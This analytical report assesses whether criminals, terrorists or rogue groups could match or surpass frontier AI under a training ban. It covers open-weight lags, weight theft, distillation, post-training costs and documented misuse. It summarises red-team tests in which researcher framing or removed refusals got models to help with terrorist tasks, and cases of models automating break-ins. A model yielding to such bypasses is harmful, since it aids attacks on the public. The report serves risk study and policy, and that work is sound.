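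Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and looked up when a closed model had first reached each open model's score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows daily until somebody releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures count only publicly available models, so the lag behind companies' private models is probably longer.

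For a group interested in hacking, a model's cyber skills matter more than its general scores. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading open models in July 2026 for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The tests included 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program, and each model had five attempts at each task. On these tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier.

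AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. One requires 32 steps to break into completely, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it used only a few networks, none of which had active defenders. Even so, a lag of four to seven months was shorter than the six to ten months AISI measured through most of 2025.

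An open model can be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of a closed model from February 2026. But closed models improved enormously that spring, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest of them. On ExploitBench, which scores how far a model gets in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 57.2% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

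CAISI also wrote its own software test and kept it private so that no developer could train on the answers. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on it and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. The two models scored almost the same on public tests of high-school mathematics, which suggests that public tests can make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

Open models have largely repeated the spring's jump in hacking ability, though in July AISI could not tell whether they would. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, could build complete attacks without human help, five months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Epoch's estimate, in Barry's October paper *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months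 behind on cyber*, is slightly less favorable, placing GLM-5.3 where closed models had stood six to seven months before. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap has broadly held.

All these lags depend on companies like Moonshot and Z.ai continuing to train open models, which a worldwide ban would stop. The best open model would then stay behind the best closed model for as long as the ban lasted, so outlaws could not take the lead just by downloading it. But a ban could not take away the copies already downloaded, and people downloaded GLM-5.3 from one popular site about 410,000 times in a single month.

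### Stealing the weights

A thief could start with a model as good as the leading developers have, possibly an unreleased one. Under a ban, that model would remain among the best in the world, so any successful further training would put the thief ahead. Theft therefore leads more directly than downloading an open model to the outcome that the "only outlaws" argument predicts.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study from the American research institute RAND, sorts attackers into five levels. The lowest level is amateurs, and the second is professional hackers looking for easy targets. The third covers organised cybercrime groups, well-funded terrorist organisations and disloyal employees. RAND's example at this level is about ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million. The top two levels are the hacking agencies of capable states, which might spend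 $10 million on a standard operation and up to $1 billion on a top priority. RAND also defines five levels of security, each of which should stop most attackers at the same-numbered level.

A cartel could easily find $10 million, but it would still be at a disadvantage to a state's hackers, who have spent years building tools and access and whose own police aren't trying to arrest them.

Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It said the new measures should protect the weights from criminal hackers and terrorist groups, but it did not promise protection from states that specifically target the company or from sophisticated insiders. The protection it claims is roughly RAND's third security level without the defense against disloyal employees, and outsiders have no easy way to verify it. One of the measures limits how fast data can leave the servers,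 which makes theft harder because the weights of a large model are a very large file.

The exception for insiders is worrying because organised criminals are good at bribery and threats. The best-known leaks of model weights also came from people with permission to use them. In 2023 Meta shared its first Llama model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted it publicly online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked an older model. These leaks are weak evidence of how well companies guard their best models, because Meta and Mistral had already given the files to outsiders.

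After stealing a model, a thief would have to get it working. The developer of a closed model does not publish the software that runs it, and may have written that software for chips the thief does not have. A good engineering team could probably solve these problems, but a ransomware gang would have to hire one.

### Distilling a closed model

A group can also copy some of a closed model's ability without obtaining its weights, by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own large models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

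| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | writing code and using software tools |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | reasoning, coding, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading other answers, politically safe replies |

MiniMax mostly wanted the skills Claude was best at. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers step by step, which makes good training material. It also had Claude grade answers so that it could use the grades to train another model.

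Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Criminals who already trade in false identities could presumably use the same services. But Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers, so criminals who left a similar trail might be arrested.

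Renting the computing power to train GLM-5, an open model released in February 2026, on MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would cost about $50,000. This assumes that each exchange contained 10,000 fragments of text, which is a guess. GLM-5 uses about 40 billion of its weights for each fragment, according to TechBriefly (2026). At the usual six operations per weight per fragment, training it on the whole collection once would take about 3 × 10^22 operations, or 25,000 H100-hours at 35% utilisation.

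How much the three companies gained is much less clear. Anthropic says that rapid progress at such companies depends "in significant part" on what they extract from American models, but it gives no measurement. It also favours export controls on chips, and its account supports the case for them. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek's employees had found ways round its access restrictions. Denain and Wu mention that GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but they put little weight on this because the model could have learned it from Claude's writing on the web.

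A model that learns only from Claude's answers also has no obvious way to become better than Claude. If the best open model is three to seven months behind, perfect distillation would at most close that gap, and the group would have a model only as good as one that law-abiding customers could rent.

### Whether further training can pass the frontier

To surpass the best existing models, a criminal or non-state group would need a way to improve a model without copying a better one. Reinforcement learning can do this, but it works best when a program can score the model's attempts. A program can test whether code runs or a cyberattack succeeds on a practice machine, but not whether a new laboratory procedure would work.

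GLM-5.3 is a good recent example. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai built it on the same pretrained model as GLM-5.2, so every improvement came from post-training. Z.ai announced the two models only two months apart. The last column gives the highest score of any closed model in Z.ai's comparison.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym (attacks built in two hours, out of 869) | 29 | 105 | 216 |
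| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| CyberGym (triggering known bugs) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions, with tools) | 54.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |

Further training more than tripled one hacking score and more than doubled another. It also put GLM-5.3 0.7 points ahead of the best closed model in the comparison on CyberGym, the easiest of the three hacking tests. Z.ai measured these scores itself, but they are probably close to accurate, since CAISI's score for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench was only three points below Z.ai's. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that CyberGym scores depend heavily on how much the tester tells the model about each bug, so such a small lead means little. KrASIA also judges that GLM-5.3 is not stronger than the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5, in every area.

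The closed models in the table kept improving while Z.ai worked, which they would not do under a ban. If governments had frozen the frontier in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, post-training alone would have brought an open model from far behind the frontier to almost level with it, at least on ExploitBench. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on that benchmark in CAISI's tests, and GLM-5.3 later scored 54.4% in Z.ai's. Another round or two of post-training might have put the open model ahead.

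Progress looks slower on general ability. Z.ai had done the same thing earlier in the year, turning GLM-5 into GLM-5.1 in 55 days with more post-training. According to TechBriefly, GLM-5.1 beat the leading closed models on one coding test. On Epoch AI's broader index, it rose from 146.6 to 149.9, while the best closed models of the time scored above 156. If eight points equal four months of progress, the 3.3-point rise equals a little under two months, so post-training improved the model about as fast as the frontier was moving. The gain is uncertain because the two scores' margins of error overlap.

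Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues compared models before and after such training. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when given hundreds. This suggests that training had mostly made the models reliable at things they could already do occasionally. Nvidia researchers then trained a small model for much longer, and it solved some problems that the original had not solved in any of its attempts. Both experiments used far smaller models than GLM-5.3.

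Whether post-training gives a model new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable may not matter much to a criminal or other non-state group. Raising an attack's success rate from one in 300 to one in two would be enough to make it dangerous. But if the sceptics are right that post-training adds no new abilities, each pretrained model has a limit that more post-training cannot lift, and a group that reached it would have to pretrain a better model.

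The GLM results also come from Z.ai, a company with hundreds of millions of dollars, rather than from a criminal group. Z.ai has not published how much computing power GLM-5.3's post-training used. The training tasks covered long stretches of real programming work, and somebody had to build each practice environment and make sure the model could not cheat. Part of the method is public. *GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026) describes how to keep chips busy by generating attempts separately from the training itself. AI could also do some of the work. On PostTrainBench, which tests how well an AI agent can post-train another model, GLM-5.3 scored 39.8 and GLM-5.2 scored 31.7.

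In narrow skills that computers can score, post-training can probably push an open model past a frontier that has stopped advancing. The most worrying of these skills is hacking. The evidence that post-training could do the same for general ability is weak. A former AI company would have a much better chance of achieving either than a cartel would.

### What further training costs

Post-training used to add little to the cost of a model. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model released in January 2025, is DeepSeek-V3 with further training, mostly reinforcement learning. DeepSeek put the cost of that training at $294,000, for about 147,000 chip-hours on H800s. Training V3 had taken about 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million, so post-training added roughly 5%. In an early version of the experiment, reinforcement learning alone raised the model's score on a hard mathematics contest from 16% to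 over 70%. These costs exclude failed attempts. By Raschka's count, R1 was still 130 days behind the leading closed models when it came out.

Half a year later the leaders were spending far more. xAI indicated at Grok 4's launch in July 2025 that reinforcement learning had taken about as much computing as pretraining. Half of Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours would cost nearly $250 million at $2 an hour and keep 10,000 H100s busy for about 17 months. Anyone trying to surpass a frontier that had stopped advancing might have to spend on that scale, because the leaders will already have made the cheapest improvements.

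MIRI's draft treaty would limit post-training to 10^23 operations. Without that separate limit, it would let anyone add almost 10^24 operations to an old model, many times what R1 received. Even 10^23 may be generous. DeepSeek used 147,000 chip-hours to turn V3 into R1, which at 5% to 20% utilisation comes to between 3 × 10^22 and 10^23 operations, so the whole step would probably have fitted under the limit. Grok 4's reinforcement learning would have been hundreds of times over it.

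Memory is another obstacle for small groups. The usual training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight to store the weight itself, the correction to it, and a running record of earlier corrections. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, so training it this way takes about 12,000 gigabytes, the memory of 150 H100s. The 16 H100s that the draft lets people keep unregistered have only 1,280 gigabytes in total. Their owner could leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on, which takes much less memory and often works well. But at DeepSeek's rate of progress, 16 chips would need about a year to do what was done for R1.

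A group with the 1,776 chips that Hao Global is thought to have smuggled into China would have many times the memory needed to train GLM-5.3, and could repeat R1's post-training in three and a half days.

### What it takes to run a model

Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. The chips need to hold only the weights, and in the 8-bit format each weight takes one byte, so GLM-5.3 fits into about 753 gigabytes. A single server with eight H200 chips has enough memory, costs about $450,000 and draws roughly 10 kilowatts. By contrast, buying the 1,900 H100s needed to train Kimi K2.5 in 100 days would cost about $95 million, including servers and networking. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running them on rented H200s and newer chips. A criminal with a false identity could do the same.

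Using the model for an attack is also cheap. AISI estimated that one long attack on a simulated network, in which the model processes up to 100 million fragments of text, cost $46 with GLM-5.2 at the developer's prices. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker model, and about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

Sixteen H100s would also be enough to run GLM-5.3, so even the strictest proposed ban would let a small group run one of the best open models on chips it never had to register. GLM-5.2 can run on less hardware, though considerably more slowly. It activates only a small part of its network for each fragment of text, and noze describes a program that keeps the rest on disk and runs the model in about 25 gigabytes of memory. Smaller models run quickly on a good gaming computer, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a 2025 finding that such models match the frontier's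 performance within a year or less.

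## What criminals and terrorists already do with existing models

In most of the cases that AI companies have documented, criminals used a commercial model over the internet, often through somebody else's account, rather than running one on their own hardware. The companies watch for abuse and publish some of what they find, so the record is fairly detailed, but it mainly covers the people they caught.

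### Hacking and extortion

In 2025 a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to automate almost every stage of a series of break-ins. According to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025), Claude scouted for targets, collected passwords and got into victims' networks. It also made decisions a gang's leader would normally make, such as which data to steal, and analyzed the victims' financial records to set the ransoms.

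Within a year, several unconnected groups were working in much the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a planned mass attack that Google discovered in time. The table shows how people and models divided the work.

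| Case | What the model did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft group | Explored victims' systems, then wrote and ran programs to copy the data | Set general goals, demanded ransoms, sold data |
| A lone French-speaking activist | Helped write the attack tools and a search engine for the stolen records | Chose political parties, media and think tanks as targets, and published members' details |
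| A Russian-speaking extortionist | Tested websites for weaknesses without supervision | Listed the targets and sought $1.5–2.5 million for one victim's data |
| Criminals planning a mass attack | Probably found an unknown software flaw and helped write the attack | Planned to use it on many victims at once |

One ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of this work. The French-speaking activist, working alone, broke into at least 14 of 42 targets.

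Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers. That seems a little strong, because Anthropic picked its most notable cases and did not measure what the same people could have done without AI. In several of the worst break-ins, a person directed every step. The attackers also relied on familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and flaws that victims had not fixed. The models mostly supplied labour, which used to separate well-funded hacking teams from amateurs.

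The planned mass attack is more worrying because it depended on a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker does not know about. The flaw would have let someone who already had a valid password skip the second login check. Google Threat Intelligence Group is confident that an AI model helped, because the attack program contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. It does not think the model was Google's own Gemini. Google warned the software's maker, and the warning may have stopped the attack before it started. This was the first such case Google had identified, and it suggests that criminals are beginning to benefit from a model's skill as well as its speed.

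Writing attack software is the most common use. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, and 67.3% of them had used AI for offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Some malware now queries a model while it runs. Google Threat Intelligence Group first reported this in live operations in November 2025, in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025). One later example, PromptSpy, sends Gemini a description of the victim's phone screen and receives instructions on where to tap. Google can cut off the account such malware uses, but PromptSpy's operators can supply a new one remotely.

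### Fraud and propaganda

Language models are useful for fraud because so much of it is conversation. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes models that hold long, believable conversations with victims to gain their trust. Google's examples mostly involve government hackers, but scam compounds make their money the same way, using trafficked workers. A model, which needs no guards, could do part of these workers' job in any language.

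Criminals also use models to build the websites that fraud depends on. They probably used Lovable, a commercial service that turns written requests into working websites, to make COINBAIT, a fake cryptocurrency exchange that steals login details. At least some of the people using COINBAIT lure victims by text message and telephone. Anthropic also reports a network of fake dating apps designed to cheat their users.

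Propagandists have used models to produce far more text than people read. A French advertising agency used Claude to write or rewrite at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for some 70 fake news sites. Staff chose the political slant to suit each client, and sometimes had the same story rewritten with opposite slants for different audiences. More than 250 fake accounts commented on the articles, but hardly any real people did. Among the influence campaigns that Anthropic studied, those with the widest real audience used state media. An armed group without an outlet such as a radio station may therefore gain little from being able to generate unlimited articles.

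### Stolen accounts and "criminal" models

Because criminals depend on commercial models, they have started stealing access to them. A company's software normally reaches a paid model with a key, a secret code that also identifies the account to bill. Someone who steals a key can use the model for free, and looks like a legitimate customer to the seller. The ShinyHunters affiliates took a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys.

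Sellers on underground markets also offer models supposedly built for crime. The sellers of one, Xanthorox, advertised it as a custom AI that ran on their own machines and could write malware and phishing messages. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it was a set of free programs connected to several commercial models, including Gemini. Google then closed the accounts behind it. Another group sold cheap access to Claude, but passed its customers' questions to a different model and installed software that stole their Anthropic logins.

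Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that criminals "struggle to develop custom models" and rely on mature ones instead. Its two 2026 reports do not describe any underground model that its sellers trained from scratch. This does not prove that none exists, since a group that had secretly trained a good one might not advertise it. But the sellers of Xanthorox had an obvious reason to build the product they advertised, and evidently found it easier to fake it. They used commercial models as well as open-weight ones, presumably because the commercial ones were better or less trouble.

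Google did see frequent attempts in 2025 to copy its models by distillation. They came from companies and researchers.

### Terrorists and models without refusals

Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet, keeps a list of plots and attacks in which AI helped with the preparations. By July 2026 the list had more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. Some of these attackers would probably have gone ahead without AI, so the list does not show how many deaths AI caused. Anthropic has shut down attempts to use Claude for weapons software and biological research, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

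In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism published a pilot test of how readily models help terrorists. Its testers drew up 152 kinds of terrorist misuse and tried 26 of them on 27 models, 23 of which were open-weight. They worded requests in three ways: with an openly harmful purpose, with no stated purpose, and as research. They graded one answer per request, nearly 2,500 in all, and sent no follow-ups. To decide whether an answer gave real help, they compared it with what a competent person could find by searching the web for a similar amount of time.

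| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Full refusals | 57% |
| Warnings followed by the full answer anyway | 15% |
| Answers that gave real help beyond a web search | about a third |
| Requests answered when the user stated a harmful purpose | 17% |
| Requests answered when the user claimed to be a researcher | 42% |
| Refusals of requests about explosives | about 80% |
| Requests answered about avoiding detection, planning and autonomous operations | about two-thirds |
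| Requests answered by two models with their refusals removed | 89% and 100% |

Developers seem to have trained their models to refuse the questions they expected, such as how to make a bomb, and to have thought less about what terrorists spend most of their time doing. Whether a model's weights were open made less difference than one might guess. The safest models tested were Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi.

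Open weights matter more because of the last row of the table. People remove the refusals from downloaded models and share the altered copies publicly. Removing refusals can also make a model less capable, and the result is uncertain for the largest models. No major developer is known to have published a test of how well its open model's refusals withstand removal. A company can withdraw a closed model, but it can't recall an open one that thousands of people have already downloaded. Anthropic, for example, took Claude Fable 5 offline within days of its launch in June 2026, after the US government objected to its release to foreigners.

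The pilot collected 2,500 answers across 27 models and 26 kinds of misuse. That is three or four answers for each combination, or roughly one per wording, so the ranking of individual models means little. Two altered models are also too few to represent other altered models. Tech Against Terrorism calls its figures a lower bound because a real user would try again after a refusal. That is fair as a measure of how often models give helpful answers, but a successful attack takes much more than a helpful answer, and nobody tested whether these answers let people do anything they could not do before.

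Klempner's *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* (2026) describes a less systematic test in which the users did persist. In February 2026, testers at Alice, an AI safety company where Klempner works, posed as lone attackers and held long conversations with several leading models. In one 54-page conversation, a model gave detailed help with dangerous biological materials. Specialists with doctorates reviewed the answers for accuracy and usefulness. The test shows that such failures happen, but Klempner does not say how often the models failed.

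Long conversations with a model could be especially useful to people working alone, because a model might explain why an experiment failed, which a manual cannot do. Klempner cites a study of lone attackers between 1990 and 2012 that found 53% were socially isolated, so they presumably had few people to ask. Lone attackers are also the least able to train a model themselves.

### Why a group might train its own model

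For a group that wants money, training looks like a bad investment. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* points out that a few hundred dollars buys access to models that can outprogram nearly everyone. A fast follower's hardware and a year of staff would cost around $0.6 billion. The group could also lose everything to a police raid before the model was finished, so it should go ahead only if it expects enough extra profit to make up for the risk:

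> extra profit needed = cost ÷ chance of success

With a 50% chance of success, the group would need about $1.2 billion, more than all ransomware gangs combined are known to have taken in 2025.

The return on training a model is only the profit beyond what a gang would have made with a rented one. A more capable model would probably let the gang break into more places. But in Anthropic's cases, people still chose the victims and turned the stolen data into money, and a better model would not launder the ransom or make victims more willing to pay it. While frontier models keep improving, open-weight models would also erase any lead within months.

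Criminals who want a better model have tried to steal access to one. The Russian-speaking extortionist attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to get into a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. More than a dozen ways of getting access failed, but trying them cost almost nothing compared with a training run.

AI companies can watch their customers, but a downloaded model on a private server is just as private as a home-made one, so privacy isn't a reason for a group to train its own.

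Political groups have even less patience for difficult projects, if Klempner's rule is right that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the effort a plot requires doubles. Under that rule, a task a thousand times harder would leave about one plotter in a thousand. Klempner offers no data for the rule and applies it to individuals who would have to switch to an open model, so it is only suggestive about organisations. Building a model, however, takes far more effort than switching to another one.

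A movement that wants to bring about the end of the world, as Aum Shinrikyo did, would weigh the decision differently. Expense and prison might not deter it, and it might not even mind losing control of what it built. If it decided that a superintelligence was the best way to kill everyone, it would have a motive to train one, because none exists to buy, steal or download. Few movements have had such aims, and even fewer have also had much money.

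A group that wanted mass casualties for a political purpose would have a weaker motive to train a frontier model. It would have to believe that existing models could not help enough, that a better one could, and that training it would be easier than recruiting a specialist. Brookings considers biological weapons a particularly serious risk, but the high-risk tools it identifies are specialised programs for designing viruses and proteins. A group that wanted one of those programs would have no reason to train a frontier language model.

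A ban could itself give a group a motive to train a frontier model. If every lawful developer stopped, a group that passed the best existing models could keep its lead until somebody else broke the ban or governments lifted it. If its model could find software flaws that no other model could, the ban would forbid defenders' usual response, which is to train a better model. The group could then steal on a scale that might justify the cost. The money the Binance thieves kept, for example, would pay for a fast follower's hardware several times over.

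A strict ban makes training more expensive and the resulting model more valuable. That added value might well tempt a company that already has the chips and researchers, but probably not an ordinary gang, which would have to find them first.

### Whether misuse is the whole danger

Even if criminals are mostly content with existing models, secret training may still matter. Misuse of existing models has not yet caused a visible wave of harm to the general public. In June and September 2026, Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked American adults about cyber incidents. Edelman reports in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* that the polls found no detectable increase in the share of people affected since the launch of Claude Fable 5.

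That is mildly reassuring, but polls like these can miss large increases. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes a similar Ipsos survey in October with 2,015 respondents. If the polls on cyber incidents were about that size, and roughly 17% of people reported an incident, a rise of two percentage points, or more than five million adults, would not stand out from chance.

The polls also started late. Criminals had been using AI for years by June 2026, so comparing the two polls would miss any harm that had already become normal. Scams were common by then. AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026) found that 17% of American adults said they had been tricked into giving away money, and Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026) found the same share in a separate survey of 4,682 people. Neither figure shows how many of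 those scams involved AI.

Polls of individuals can also miss attacks on organisations, which were most of the victims in Anthropic's cases. One was an airline whose systems held tens of millions of passenger records. Passengers might never learn of the break-in, and so would not report it in a poll.

Fable 5 is also an odd test of criminal use, because Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in the cases it described, apart from one attempt at distillation. The polls are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if criminals could freely use a model that good. Criminals could not have downloaded an equivalent by the second poll, because the best open-weight model was still six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking skills, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

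According to Epoch AI (2026), notable organisations published about 1,550 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. Much of this increase is probably good news, because AI companies had begun using their models to find flaws before attackers did. But publishing a flaw also shows attackers how to target anyone who is slow to install the fix, and a poll of individuals would not reveal that risk until the attacks succeeded.

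Polls of ordinary incidents can provide little evidence about rare disasters, such as an attack on a power grid or an engineered disease. The absence of a disaster with today's models is also weak evidence about the more capable models that a ban on training is meant to prevent. Supporters of a ban mainly fear a superintelligence that escapes its developers' control, which could happen without any criminal involvement.

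Misuse and secret training also call for different enforcement. Michael O'Hanlon argues in the Brookings collection that AI will be harder to regulate than nuclear technology, partly because computers lack a large and distinctive physical footprint. That is true of a single server, which is all a criminal may need to run a finished model, but much less true of a site large enough to train one.

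## How quickly the requirements fall

Training a frontier model takes a large site today, but each year a smaller site can do the same work. The cost of reaching any fixed level of ability has fallen steeply, even though the most advanced model costs more to train each year, 2.4 times as much by Cottier and colleagues' estimate and 3.5 times by Rahman's.

The falling price matters most under a ban, because a group trying to pass a frozen frontier has a nearly fixed target.

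### Where the savings come from

Cheaper chips account for the smaller part of the fall in requirements. Rahman uses an Epoch AI estimate that a dollar buys 1.37 times as much AI computation each year, which halves the price of a given training run about every 2.2 years. The trend isn't smooth. For example, H100 rental prices rose above $2 an hour in 2026.

Better methods matter more. Researchers measure them by how much less computation a new model needs to match an old one. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed for pretraining had fallen by a factor of three each year since 2012, and the MIRI draft treaty relies on the same figure. Newer estimates are mostly higher. They include those in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually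 be 60× per Year* (2025).

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in computation needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Models with the best methods of their time | about 9× | 3× to 40× |
| Epoch AI | All training, a best guess | about 10× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher | Matching abilities that somebody already has | about 20× | 2× to 200× |

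The ranges are very wide because companies rarely disclose how much computation they used, and tests of ability go out of date quickly. Developers also train models to do well on the tests, which makes progress look faster. Parker Whitfill has argued that the method behind the 3× figure could overstate progress by a factor of up to nine. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* adds that several well-known estimates of 3× to 4× measure different things and agree only by coincidence.

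Scher sorted models by their test scores and tracked the least computation that anyone had needed to reach each score. That computation fell by a median of 16-fold a year, or about 60-fold by a weighted average. As a check, Scher compared two Chinese models by hand. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, beat it with about a tenth of the computation. A critic replied that the method can't be reliable, because its results for individual scores ranged from almost no fall to a fall of nearly 20,000-fold. The critic still expected a roughly 13-fold fall over the following year.

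These high rates describe catching up, which can be faster than progress at the frontier because latecomers can learn from finished models, a method called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early small model that kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from with 3% of the computation. If a ban held, outlaws would have no more advanced models to learn from. Scher's figure therefore indicates how quickly it gets easier for them to match existing models, many of which they can download anyway, but it is a poor guide to how soon they could surpass those models.

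Better data explains much of the progress that researchers used to credit to better methods. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025 and found that the data had contributed more, though they warn that it would be naive to conclude that design hardly mattered. The 2019 dataset held about 9 billion fragments of text, all from pages that Reddit users had linked to. The 2025 dataset draws on the whole web and uses a trained program to pick the most useful text. The 2025 dataset is also open, so an outlaw group could download it.

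### Gains that appear only at large scale

The most important new methods seem to save a smaller proportion of computation in small training runs than in large ones, so small developers gain less from them, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained very small language models and removed modern features to measure each one's contribution. Most features cut the computation needed by less than half. All the improvements they tested, including the change from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer that nearly all language models now use, added up to a 7.9-fold saving, whereas a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold saving between 2012 and 2023.

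Most of that gap disappears if the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run. In experiments, the transformer needed about 8 times less computation than the older design to reach a modest standard and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the amounts of computation used in 2023 and found that the transformer would need about 350 times less. They estimate that the switch to the transformer and a better rule for dividing computation between model size and data account for 88% of the progress they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. For training runs of only 10^16 operations, methods may have improved just 20-fold over the whole period.

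This extrapolates a long way from small experiments. The largest used about 10^18 operations, ten thousand times fewer than the 2023 budgets, and none covered post-training. But researchers at the University of Chicago reached a compatible conclusion from a survey of earlier work. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, they found that the biggest advances had needed large amounts of computation to develop and test.

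In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the research organisation Forethought applies these results to bans. It calculates that if training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations since 2017, efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of that slower progress came from the transformer, a gain that cannot be repeated. A hard cap on the size of training runs would therefore slow progress in methods by itself, and governments would have less need to restrict research.

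This helps a ban, but it handicaps outlaws less than it might seem. A group able to perform 10^24 or 10^25 operations is not small by the standards of these experiments, and it would get most of the benefit of every method already known. It would have more trouble with future methods, because it would gain nothing from one that helps only at 10^27 operations and would struggle to discover such a method itself.

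### A projection from $490 million

Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train in 2025. The price of an equally good model in later years depends on how quickly methods and chips improve:

> later cost = $490 million ÷ (yearly gain from methods × yearly gain from chips)^years

Without restrictions, Rahman's yearly rates of improvement are 3× for methods and 1.37× for chips, or 4.11× together. At that rate, the cost of achieving the same result falls about 1,170-fold in five years, to $0.4 million. Under a strict ban, Rahman assumes rates of 1.5× and 1.06×, or 1.59× together, so the cost falls to $48 million after five years and about $5 million after ten.

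Rahman chose the slowed rates after corresponding with Scher and colleagues, who want their treaty to stop progress completely. The rates are assumptions that nobody can check, because there has never been a worldwide ban on AI research. The table shows what happens if they are wrong. Its last column gives the time until the cost falls to $16 million, which many criminal groups could pay.

| Scenario | Methods | Chips | Cost after 5 years | Cost after 10 years | Years until $16 million |
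|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 3× | 1.37× | $0.4 million | about $360 | 2.4 |
| Chip progress slows, research continues | 3× | 1.06× | $1.5 million | about $5,000 | 3.0 |
| Research slows less than Rahman assumes | 2× | 1.06× | $11 million | $0.3 million | 4.6 |
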